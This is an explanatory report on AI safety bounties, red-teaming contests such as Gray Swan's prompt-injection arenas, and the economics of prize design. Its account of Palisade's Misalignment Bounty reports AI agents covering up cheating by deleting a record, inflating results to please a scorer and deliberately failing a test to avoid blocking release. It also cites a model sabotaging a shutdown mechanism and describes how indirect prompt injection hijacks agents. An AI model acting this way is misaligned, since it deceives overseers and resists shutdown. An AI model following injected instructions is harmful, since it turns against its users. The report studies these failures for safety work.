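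Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has studied AI safety bounties, advises organisers to pay particular attention to the prize criteria. Palisade had eight. Four concerned the quality of the evidence: the scenario had to be plausible, it had to be within the abilities of current or near-future AI, the outcome had to involve real harm or an ethical violation, and the misbehaviour had to arise without a contrived prompt. Three concerned the audience: the example should be likely to spread widely, present a threat that non-experts could understand, and take no more than two or three sentences to explain. The remaining criterion was novelty, and Palisade warned entrants against submitting well-known cases such as cheating at chess.

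Under these criteria, an entry could lose because it was dull or familiar, even if the misbehaviour was real. Turtayev and colleagues do not say how many of the 286 unsuccessful entries failed for each reason, so the nine awards do not show how many cases were genuine. Other researchers could count the genuine cases, because Palisade published the submissions.

The top prize went to a puzzle in which the agent had to work out the moves itself, without writing a program. The agent wrote one anyway, and when the game detected this and created a file recording the cheating, the agent tried to delete the file. In another winning entry, an agent inflated a measurement in a report from 0.7 to 5.21 seconds because the program scoring the report rewarded large differences.

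In one winning entry, which is directly relevant to capability evaluations, the agent took two multiple-choice tests. The file containing the hacking test stated that a score of nine or ten out of ten would prevent the model's release. The agent wrote in its notes that it needed to score no more than eight, and deliberately got two questions wrong. The questions were elementary, so it was not hiding a dangerous skill. But a model that behaves this way on a serious test could score low no matter how good its scaffold was.

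The awards are weaker evidence about how often agents misbehave. Two of the nine winners used the same number-guessing game with different models, so the set contains eight scenarios. The game's instructions told the agent that refusing counted as failure and that judges would read only its own account of what it had done, which strongly hinted that it could cheat without being caught. Turtayev and colleagues mark such hints in the winning prompts. They also acknowledge that entrants could keep revising a scenario until it produced misbehaviour, and that Palisade did not test variations.

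In an earlier Palisade experiment, o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. The bounty lacks comparable rates, but running each winning scenario 100 times, with and without the hints, would provide them. At $3,750, the bounty was a cheap way to find out which scenarios deserve that work.

### Large contests to break safeguards

Contests to break safeguards can handle far more entries, because software does most of the judging. Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, runs such contests on a website called the Arena. Many of its tests concern indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent act against its user's wishes.

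The AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, sponsored by AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Entrants tried to make 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated settings, such as finance, healthcare and customer support, without knowing which model they were attacking. They could win prizes for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to break a model. An AI system judged each submission, and experts from AISI could review disputed decisions.

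*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports 1.8 million attempted attacks by almost 2,000 people, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The paper's own average success rate of 12.7% is per user session, and a session could presumably include several attempts. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%.

Every model failed repeatedly on every type of behaviour the contest targeted. Far fewer than 1.8 million attempts would have shown a government that these models could be broken. The additional attempts were more useful as material for a new test. The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. Most of the models broke their rules on nearly all the behaviours within 10 to 100 tries per behaviour.

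Gray Swan (2025) says it awarded the full $171,800 in prizes, or about $2.80 per successful attack. The price was this low both because the models were easy to break and because the contest was efficient.

Gray Swan then ran a harder contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with $40,000 in prizes. Entrants had to hijack an agent and also keep its final reply from revealing that anything had gone wrong. In most scenarios, a program checked what the agent had done and a language model scored its reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. They submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded.

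The prize pool and the number of entrants were both about 77% smaller than in the 2025 challenge, so the prize money came to about $86 per entrant in both contests. With only two contests, this could easily be a coincidence. The second contest was also shorter and more difficult, which may have discouraged people from entering.

### How much the models differed

All 13 models failed at least once, but at very different rates. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of attempts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37. Attacks on Anthropic's smaller models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, succeeded 1.0% and 1.3% of the time.

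More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between scores on a science benchmark and attack success rates was −0.31, which could be due to chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar scores on that benchmark, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini.

Conditions in the contest differed between models. Entrants could choose which models to attack, and they made 12,000 attempts on Opus and 19,600 on Gemini. Gray Swan turned reasoning off for most models but left it on for Gemini, Kimi K2 and Haiku. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the results of the best and worst models. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the ranking stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated. In a separate test on Kimi K2, reasoning made the model slightly harder to break, so reasoning probably did not cause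 Gemini's poor result.

Dziemian and colleagues also ran a selected set of 2,679 successful attacks against every model, which removes the effect of people's choices during the contest. Opus again did best, with a failure rate of 2.5%. But Gemini failed less often (45%) than Alibaba's Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). The contest is therefore good evidence that Opus was the most robust of these models against these attackers, but weaker evidence about which was the least robust.

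In the reruns, the 44 selected attacks that had broken Opus worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that had broken Qwen worked on Opus. An organiser with a limited budget would learn more from a few successful attacks on the strongest model than from thousands on the weakest, because attacks that break the strongest model reveal weaknesses that many models share.

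The 8,648 successes represent far fewer separate discoveries. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so an attack with one word changed would still count as new. They found that one person had contributed 63 nearly identical attacks, which between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A few skilled entrants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. An organiser might not have thought to invite such a person, as with CAI in Palisade's contests.

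### Whether a contest finds the worst case

Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single-turn attack. Entrants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would usually have to guess. But the rates are an upper bound only for attackers of similar skill, since a better attacker with the same information could succeed more often.

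OpenAI has since built GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models, and tested it on a copy of the contest (Help Net Security, *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test*, 2026). GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*). So a contest with hundreds of entrants can still leave a large elicitation gap, and its results are a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

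The contest data had already suggested this. On every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, and attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas when the contest ended. Some later successes may have repeated earlier ones with small changes, but the organisers had no reason to think that attackers had found every attack that worked.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped plan the analysis. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that such contests are a valuable way to assess frontier models, because fixed sets of known attacks go out of date while real attackers adapt. CAISI also thinks comparisons between models can help users understand the risks of each. It planned to use the data to improve its own tests and advise on the design of later contests.

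CAISI's first conclusion is well supported. Some models that resist old attacks still fail against people who can change their approach, and a contest attracts many such people. CAISI's point about comparing models needs more caution. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating attack success rates as measures of real-world security, because attackers spread their effort unevenly. A user could reasonably consider a difference between 0.5% and 8.5%, but not one between 1.0% and 1.3%.

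It is harder to tell whether the contests made models safer. Gray Swan gave the participating companies the attacks on their own models, and gave AISI and CAISI the full data. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model than those in the contest, failed in 16% of the reruns, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but nobody has separated the effect of the contest data from that of other changes.

### The contest of October 2026

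Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. The prize pool of $300,000 was its largest so far, and Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the contest. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November. Kahn's report dates from the launch, so it contains no results.

The rules require a person to direct each AI agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent's misbehaviour. If entrants also use AI to devise their attacks, the results will measure the combined ability of people and their tools, as at NeuroGrid. GPT-Red's results suggest that a contest without AI-devised attacks will understate what attackers can do.

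Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack frontier models. In 2024, most targets were chatbots, which clever wording could often break within a day. Companies have since strengthened their models, and setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill. Gray Swan has responded with beginner exercises, training certificates and a route into paid testing work.

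The size of the Arena's community is consistent with Fredrikson's account. Kahn puts it at about 15,000 people, based on its online chat group, and Gray Swan (2026) gave a figure of more than 23,000 on 1 December. Both figures include members who may not be competing. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had 464 entrants, only a few of whom contributed the most useful attacks.

Gray Swan also uses what it learns from the Arena to build standing tests. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, publishes results from 17 benchmarks, including one for indirect prompt injection. These tests may be the contests' most lasting product, because they can be run on every new model without another prize pool. But they will need new attacks as developers learn to block the old ones, so Gray Swan will still depend on skilled contest entrants.

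### OpenAI's standing bounties

Bug bounties stay open for whatever people find, unlike contests, which last a few weeks. On 25 March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause harm but do not count as ordinary security flaws. It covers agents that take harmful actions, leaks of the company's confidential information and ways round its account restrictions. Reports of harmful actions by agents must show plausible and material harm.

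OpenAI excluded jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, from its public bounty, though it pays for some of them through separate private programmes. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes OpenAI's explanation that disallowed content is "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". The exclusion makes sense for a company that wants a list of problems it can fix, but it leaves the public bounty much less useful for judging how well the safeguards work overall.

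The bounty has paid out little. The technology news site DIGIT counted two rewards, averaging $500, in the days after the launch. OpenAI's older bounty for security flaws had rewarded 417 findings by then. The newer bounty's total had reached six when the forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* appeared, during OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty. The average reward over the previous three months was $250, the minimum.

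The forum post gives several possible explanations for the low number: OpenAI's products may already be robust, which the post's author considers most likely; too few people may know about the bounty; or OpenAI may be accepting too few reports. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because the company does not publish how many reports it rejects or why. Six rewards out of ten reports would suggest that hardly anyone was looking, while six out of 10,000 would suggest either robust products or strict judging.

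The post also criticises a rule that an attack which hijacks a user's agent must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. This threshold is too high for harm that needs only one success. An attack that works one time in 20 would not qualify, yet somebody who tried it 50 times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

OpenAI has a practical reason for the rule, since its engineers need to reproduce a problem to tell whether they have fixed it. Gray Swan's data suggest that the threshold would not exclude everything. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. OpenAI's detailed terms also accept less reliable, high-impact attacks if the finder can show that they were not flukes. Paying less for unreliable attacks, instead of excluding most of them, would give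 the company more information about rare failures.

OpenAI's private biology bounties are narrower. They reward a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer every question in a set that its biological safeguards should block. For GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) used ten questions and offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several different prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a method that worked on five questions. Entrants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement.

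On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000, for both GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether anyone had won the earlier prizes. It may have raised the reward because nobody had succeeded and it wanted people to try harder, or because somebody had succeeded and it wanted more reports. An unclaimed prize would be some evidence that the safeguards worked, but only if OpenAI disclosed how many people had tried and for how long.

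OpenAI still offers far more for conventional software flaws than for biology findings. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that in November 2026 the company more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its reward ranges for most security findings. The maximum is now more than three times the top biology reward. Few finders will earn either, so the maximum is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of its spending.

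### Costs and yields

The table compares the programmes by what they paid, received and accepted. Prize money excludes the cost of staff, computing and building the tests, for which the organisers give no totals. "Unknown" marks figures missing from the sources discussed above.

| Programme | Prize money | Entries | Useful yield | Main gap in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK evaluation bounty, 2024 | £3,000–£15,000 expected per successful task, plus £2,000 for computing | Unknown | Unknown | Whether AISI used what it bought |
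| Humanity's Last Exam | $500,000 | More than 70,000 attempts | 2,500 public questions, some with disputed answers | How many answers are wrong |
| ChatGPT Feedback Contest, 2022 | Up to $10,000 in credits | About 1,500 | 20 prizewinning reports | Whether the reports led to changes |
| Misalignment Bounty, 2025 | $3,750 | 295 | 9 winning examples in 8 scenarios | How often the behaviour recurs |
| AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, 2025 | $171,800 | 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people | About 62,000 successes, of which 4,700 went into a benchmark | How many distinct weaknesses they represent |
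| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | $40,000 | 271,588 attempts by 464 people | 8,648 successes, of which 2,679 went into a benchmark | Whether the data made later models safer |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Black, 2026 | $300,000 offered | Unknown | Unknown | All results |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, 2026 | $250 on average in the latest three months reported | Unknown | 6 rewarded reports by mid-2026 | Number of rejected reports and reasons |
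| OpenAI biology bounties, 2025–2026 | Up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, later $50,000 | Unknown | Unknown | Number of entrants, their effort and any winners |

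## How should the payments be designed?

The sponsor of an elicitation bounty wants the highest valid score it can get for its money. It can try to attract more teams or to make each team work harder, but a prize that achieves one of these aims may be poorly suited to the other.

### Why more entrants help

Suppose each team's score is an independent draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. The expected best score is about 67 with five teams, 78 with 20 and 88 with 100. Going from five teams to 20 adds about 11 points, while the next 80 teams together add only about ten.

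Real teams share models and tools, so their scores are not independent. If the scores of any two teams have a correlation of ρ, the expected best score is

50 + 15 × √(1 − ρ) × m

where m is the expected maximum of that many independent draws from a standard normal distribution (1.16 for five teams, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100).

| Teams | Independent (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
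| 5 | 67 | 62 | 58 |
| 20 | 78 | 70 | 63 |
| 100 | 88 | 77 | 67 |

If the correlation between teams is 0.8, a hundred teams do no better than five independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation in a real elicitation contest, but two of the four agents that solved 19 challenges in Palisade's first contest used Claude Code. A sponsor should therefore pay for variety as well as for more teams, for example by adding a prize for the best entry that does not use the most popular scaffold.

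### Why more entrants can also hurt

A team that faces many rivals has less reason to work hard. In a standard model of contests, each team's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, and n equally able teams each spend V(n − 1)/n² competing for a prize of V. For a $10,000 prize, each of two teams spends $2,500, each of five spends $1,600, and each of 20 spends $475. Total spending rises with the number of teams, even though each team spends less.

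Some economists have concluded that sponsors should restrict entry. Curtis Taylor showed in 1995 that free and open entry is generally not the best policy for a research tournament. Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale found in 2003 that, in a large class of contests, the sponsor does best by inviting two competitors and letting them bid for the size of their prize. Their model concerns innovations whose quality a court could not verify, so it applies less well to elicitation, where an operator can rerun an agent and check its score.

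Christian Terwiesch and Yi Xu pointed out in 2008 that a larger field also brings more varied solutions, which can outweigh the loss of effort. In 2011, Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani reported that extra competitors in 9,661 software contests reduced everyone's effort but made an exceptional solution more likely. This trade-off was more favorable when nobody knew which approach would work than on routine problems.

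Elicitation may take many quick attempts or months of work on tools. Nobody at Meta foresaw that adding one sentence could raise a model's score on Meta's buffer-overflow test by as much as 46 points, and having many people make quick attempts is a good way to find such a fix. But when a task needs months of work, a hundred teams that each have a 1% chance of winning may all decide not to try. A sponsor can deal with both cases by opening the first round to everyone and then paying a few finalists to continue.

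### What it costs to attract a team

Teams enter as long as they expect to profit. If n equally able teams compete for a prize of V and each spends c, a team's expected profit is V/n − c. This falls to zero when n reaches V/c, so teams stop entering near that number. A $10,000 prize attracts about 20 teams if entering costs $500.

In the model with independent scores, doubling the prize would attract about 40 teams and raise the expected best score from 78 to 82. The sponsor would have to offer $50,000 to get 100 teams and an expected best score of 88. The original $10,000 would also attract 100 teams if the sponsor cut each team's cost of entry to $100. Giving each team $400 in computing credits would save nothing, because the credits would cost $40,000 and bring the total to $50,000. A working test environment is a better investment, since the operator builds it once and every team can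 use it.

When entry stops at V/c, the teams' combined costs equal the prize. A sponsor therefore gets about as much work as it pays for, unless entrants have motives other than money, as they often do. Patrick Levermore's 2023 Rethink Priorities report on AI safety bounties notes that users of the bug bounty platform HackerOne have repeatedly ranked learning new skills above money as a motive. The winners of the Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest to improve film recommendations, apparently put more than $1 million worth of effort into their algorithm, according to *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems* (Abernethy and Frongillo, 2018).

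Levermore estimates that bug bounties attract roughly one participant per $50 of prize money. At that rate, Palisade's $7,500 in prizes would have attracted 150 teams. It attracted seven agents, two of them Palisade's own, which works out to $1,500 for each outside agent.

The comparison is misleading because the $50 figure divides HackerOne's annual payouts by all registered accounts, and fewer than 1% of those accounts have ever earned a prize. If that was already true in 2021, when HackerOne had a million accounts and companies paid out about $57 million, at most 10,000 people received an average of at least $5,700 each. Palisade's contest cost more than $50 per entrant but less than $5,700. The $86 per entrant in Gray Swan's two contests is a better guide for a sponsor because it is an average over people who competed. However, attacking a ready-made agent takes much less preparation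 than building one.

The small prize pool, which Petrov and Volkov treat as evidence that open elicitation is cheap, leaves out the value of the builders' time. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the 500 hours that CAI's builders put into their scaffold were worth $50,000, nearly seven times the whole pool and 67 times the $750 they received. The 17 hours spent on Imperturbable were worth $1,700 at the same wage. The assumed wage is not high, since AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 an hour for new evaluations.

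Palisade paid so little because CAI's builders had other uses for their framework. A small prize can attract tools that people have already built, which is often what an evaluator needs, but it can't fund a tool that nobody has another reason to build. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning would need a $250,000 prize to justify 500 hours of work that had no other use.

Many able people could not take that gamble even for $250,000. Delaney notes in *AI safety prizes* that entrants may be too poor or too risk-averse to fund months of work in the hope of a prize, and suggests combining prizes with upfront payments. AISI did this on a small scale with its £2,000 for computing.

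### Four ways to divide the money

Suppose a developer's own test scores its model at 40 out of 100, and a sponsor has up to $60,000 to spend on raising that score. Team A reaches 55 in the first week, Team B reaches 70 in the third, Team C reaches 75 in the fifth, and Team D reaches 74 in the sixth. The table compares four ways to pay the teams: a single prize, three prizes of $30,000, $20,000 and $10,000, a bounty for reaching 80, and a payment of $1,000 for each point by which a team improves on the best verified score so far.

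| Payment scheme | A (55) | B (70) | C (75) | D (74) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | $0 | $0 | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Three prizes | $0 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Threshold of 80 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Each improvement | $15,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $35,000 |

A single prize gives a strong team the most reason to finish first, but it can discourage other teams from competing. Abernethy and Frongillo argue that such contests end up with only a few serious competitors, because second place pays nothing and newcomers do not expect to catch up. The leaders also keep their methods secret, so other teams waste time rediscovering them.

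Offering several prizes keeps more teams in the contest. Some of the money pays for results that do not raise the best score, but a second-place result is still useful if it confirms the first. Team D's 74, reached with a different scaffold, would make it harder to dismiss Team C's 75 as a fluke.

A threshold bounty suits a developer that has promised to act once its model reaches a certain level. The sponsor knows what it is buying, but the bounty is a poor way to measure anything below the threshold. In this example, C would have no financial reason to report a score of 75, and the sponsor might wrongly conclude that its own 40 was close to the limit. Abernethy and Frongillo make a similar criticism of the Netflix Prize, which required a 10% improvement. A 9.9% improvement would have earned nothing, and a 20% improvement would have earned no more than a 10% one.

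Paying for each improvement avoids this problem and limits the cost. At $1,000 per point, the payments are for 55 − 40, 70 − 55 and 75 − 70 points. The intermediate scores cancel, so the total is always $1,000 times the difference between the final score and the first. A team cannot earn more by splitting one improvement into several small ones, and it risks being overtaken if it waits.

The sponsor can also pay more for some points than for others. It could pay $500 a point up to a score of 70 and $3,000 a point above that, and the total would still depend only on the starting and final scores. A higher rate near the top makes sense because the last improvements are usually the hardest and may matter most in deciding whether to release the model.

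A sponsor should pay for a serious in-house attempt before setting the starting score, so that it doesn't pay as much for obvious corrections as for discoveries. At $1,000 a point, the person who added one sentence to Meta's test would have earned up to $46,000.

### How payment for improvements would work

The full mechanism that Abernethy and Frongillo propose resembles a betting market. The operator publishes a starting solution to a prediction problem. A participant proposes a change and deposits enough money to cover the largest loss the change could cause. The operator then publishes the changed solution for others to build on. When the contest closes, the operator reveals the test data and settles each bet by the formula

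profit = error before the change − error after the change

Participants lose money if their changes make the solution worse. In total, the operator pays only for the improvement from the first solution to the last, and it can scale the payments so that the largest possible bill fits its budget. Because a deposit may deter newcomers, Abernethy and Frongillo suggest giving the first participants vouchers to bet with.

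Payments can be designed so that a participant who knows the true distribution of the test data provably earns the most, on average, by proposing the best solution. This result is theoretical, though, and applying it to elicitation raises two problems. Checking a new prediction formula, as in the original examples, takes almost no computation, but checking a new scaffold means running a frontier model again. Publishing the best scaffold after every step would also give it to people who want to use the model for crime.

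An operator could keep the scaffolds secret and publish only the scores, but then payment by improvement would favor teams that submit early. In the example above, C would receive only $5,000 because B had submitted first, even if C had worked longer than anyone and built its scaffold without B's help. Payment by improvement is fairest when teams can use each other's work, so for sensitive tasks the operator would need to share the scaffolds within a vetted group. A simpler option is Delaney's suggestion of intermediate prizes for partial results, on condition that the winners share those results.

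### Levermore's three programmes

Levermore bases part of his advice on the ChatGPT Feedback Contest. OpenAI staff spent about two days writing its prize criteria and a few more days judging entries. One researcher told Levermore that OpenAI had gained no valuable new insights from the 1,500 entries, mainly because of mistakes in setting up the contest. In future, the researcher would ask each entrant for several examples of the same problem, to help distinguish a weakness from a one-off odd answer.

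Levermore recommends trying three programmes.

| | Capability bounty | Judged contest | Invited testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Independent evaluator, preferably with the developer's consent | AI developer | Third party working with the developer |
| Entrants | Anyone | Anyone | About 20 vetted people |
| What wins | A dangerous capability that evaluators had not found | Behaviour the developer had tried to prevent | A broad range of findings |
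| Access | Public models | Public model | Private model, for one week |
| Size of each prize | $1,000 to $1 million | $100 to $10,000 | Up to $100,000 |
| Expected spending | $500,000 | $50,000 | $260,000, including travel |
| Staff time | 4 months | 1 month | 6 months |

The staff times are the sums of Levermore's separate estimates. They are rough, because his own totals for the last two programmes are different (1.5 months and four months).

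Levermore ranks the capability bounty first. Organisers of other AI prizes told him that precise criteria attract more talented people, because they can be confident of being paid if they succeed. A judged contest is easier to set up, but a strong team may not want to spend weeks on it and then depend on a panel's taste.

The capability bounty is also the closest of the three to open-market elicitation, and its budget is the least certain. Levermore set the maximum prize at $1 million, a tenth of what another writer had suggested for a pilot prize in alignment research. He expects nobody to win a top prize, but a sponsor would still need to have the million available, because being unable to pay a winner would destroy the sponsor's credibility.

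Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR AI, suggested to Levermore a way to make a judged contest less risky for entrants. An entrant first describes the kind of problem they hope to demonstrate, and the organiser decides whether it is worth finding and commits to a price. AISI's evaluation bounty worked similarly. The method suits unusual ideas, which no list of criteria would include, but somebody has to read all the proposals.

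### Breslav's competing evaluators

Levermore's programmes pay individuals or small teams for a particular finding. In a set of short notes, the software engineer Andrey Breslav (2023) proposes a permanent industry in which many businesses would compete to evaluate each frontier model before its release, and the developer would pay. Breslav wants these businesses to have a reason to find problems and keep improving their methods.

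The bounty would be proportional to the cost of training the model. At a rate of 1%, for example, a model that cost $200 million to train would carry a bounty of $2 million. This rule is convenient because spending on evaluation would grow with spending on AI, and evaluators could predict the size of their market. But training cost is an imperfect measure of danger. A cheap model trained to imitate an expensive one could have many of the same abilities but would carry a small bounty.

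Breslav also lists a "decaying bounty pool". If the reward shrank by 10% a week, a finding worth $100,000 at the start would be worth about $66,000 four weeks later. Evaluators would report early, while the developer could still postpone the release. But evaluators would also have less reason to keep looking each week, and people often find better scaffolds months after a model comes out. A small permanent bounty after release would reward those later findings.

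Evaluators who depend on developers for work may hesitate to find too many problems. Breslav's bounty counteracts this by paying evaluators for the problems they find instead of for approvals, provided that the developer cannot choose which evaluators take part or decide whether a finding counts.

### Withheld findings and duplicates

A team may earn more by keeping a scaffold to itself than by entering it in a contest. It could sell the scaffold, use it to collect bug bounties or save it for a contest with a larger prize. Abernethy and Frongillo note that the Netflix Prize, which required the winner to reveal its algorithm, gave companies with proprietary methods a reason not to enter. An operator that only needs a score can let such companies run their agents in a sealed environment and pay them without seeing the code. If the operator also wants the method, it should pay for that separately.

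Developers can withhold findings too. Levermore warns that a bounty with strict secrecy could make matters worse, because people who would have published an example of dangerous behaviour might sell it to the company instead. OpenAI had not released the entries to its feedback contest when he wrote. He recommends that organisers announce before the contest what they will publish.

Duplicate reports have become more common because many people now search with the same AI tools. Maintainers of open-source software sometimes receive reports of the same flaw on several consecutive days, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. Most bug bounties pay only the first finder, which rewards speed and saves money. But this wastes the later finders' time, and they may stop looking after it happens a few times.

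Sponsors should also be willing to pay for duplicate reports, because the overlap between teams helps estimate the total number of flaws. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and five are the same. If the second team's 15 were a random sample, the first team had found about a third of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 60. Teams that use similar tools will overlap more than this calculation assumes, so the true total is probably higher. A small fixed payment for each independent duplicate would give later finders a reason to report it. To prevent people from resubmitting a friend's discovery, the operator could pay only for duplicates that arrive before the flaw becomes public and that include a record of the search.

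### Collusion and overfitting

A developer can gain from pushing a result up or down. It may want a high score for advertising, and could give a favoured team inside knowledge of the model. If a high score would delay a release, it may instead want a low one, and could pay a team not to submit its best agent. If the delay would cost the developer $10 million, it could offer far more than a $50,000 prize, so the team would have little reason to refuse.

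Raising the prize to match the developer's stake would be too expensive. Open entry is a better defence, because the developer would have to find and pay every team capable of the same result, including unknown ones. The operator can also require entrants to declare payments from developers and can keep the sponsor out of the judging. Delaney similarly suggests clear criteria and independent judges for prizes funded by employees of AI companies.

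If teams are paid for improving on a starting score, a developer can submit a deliberately weak one to make it easy for a friendly team to earn money. The operator, or a team with no stake in the contest, should therefore measure the starting score.

Honest teams can overfit too, because teams that see their score after every submission tend to keep whatever raises it. If an agent scores 75 on the public tasks and 62 on new ones of the same kind, the operator should base the payment on the 62. In Abernethy and Frongillo's mechanism, nobody sees the test data until betting has closed, and a participant who has tuned a change too closely to the public examples can lose part of their deposit. Even without deposits, hidden tasks and a limit on the number of submissions would remove most of the advantage of overfitting.

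### Floods of AI-written entries

AI has made plausible reports very easy to produce, and open programmes that rely on people to check them have suffered. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the bounty began in 2019 and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000, or about $1,150 each.

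In earlier years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. Many of the rest were "AI slop", long and confident reports of flaws that did not exist. If a report takes three hours to check at $100 an hour, a fall from 15% to 5% raises the cost of checking from $2,000 to $6,000 per real vulnerability. Both figures are higher than the average reward.

Stenberg tried several remedies. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reports that he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, and that they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat but did not end the problem. curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

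The false reports then almost disappeared. By April, 15–16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities again and another 30% described ordinary bugs, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*. Stenberg mainly credits better AI tools rather than the end of the bounty, and maintainers of many other projects saw the same change.

Ending the payments did not reduce the number of reports. curl received about one every 50 hours in 2025 and one a day by April 2026. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI and that most were accurate. His team was still overwhelmed, because a good report takes longer to assess than an obviously false one. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help to assess them (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*).

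Other programmes still receive mostly junk. Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty on 1 October 2026 because automated reports had surged and the "vast majority" were invalid, according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026). Submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for OpenAI and others, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false or low-quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

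Paying for reports probably makes a flood of junk more likely, but it does not explain why some programmes avoid one. The contrast between Google, which paid, and curl, which no longer did, fits the idea that money attracts junk, and Stenberg suspects that money was a large part of curl's problem. But Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports in 2025 and saw no meaningful increase.

Weak reports are hard to deter because they cost so little to produce. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them for half an hour each would have cost about $128,000. Contrast sells security products and chose a striking case, but reviewing reports does cost far more than producing them. Each finding cost about nine cents to produce, so a $1,000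 reward would make it worth submitting one with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being accepted.

A refundable deposit changes this calculation. With a reward of b and a deposit of d, which the entrant loses if the report is invalid, submitting a report with a probability p of being valid pays only if

p × b > (1 − p) × d

With a $1,000 reward, a deposit of about $53 would make it unprofitable to submit anything with less than a 5% chance of earning the reward. Stenberg rejected an entry fee because international payments and refunds are a burden and a fee would keep out some people with real findings. A deposit has the same drawbacks. Abernethy and Frongillo's vouchers would help, especially if the operator gave them to newcomers once and to people whose earlier reports had been sound.

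Identity checks would make vouchers and bans harder to abuse. The bounty platform Intigriti used to check identities before paying a reward and now checks them before accepting a report to a paid programme. Its chief operating officer, Ed Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, suggests using public programmes with a narrow scope to find good researchers for private ones. According to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, GitHub also split its bounty into public and private schemes in July 2026, after receiving a large number of AI-written reports.

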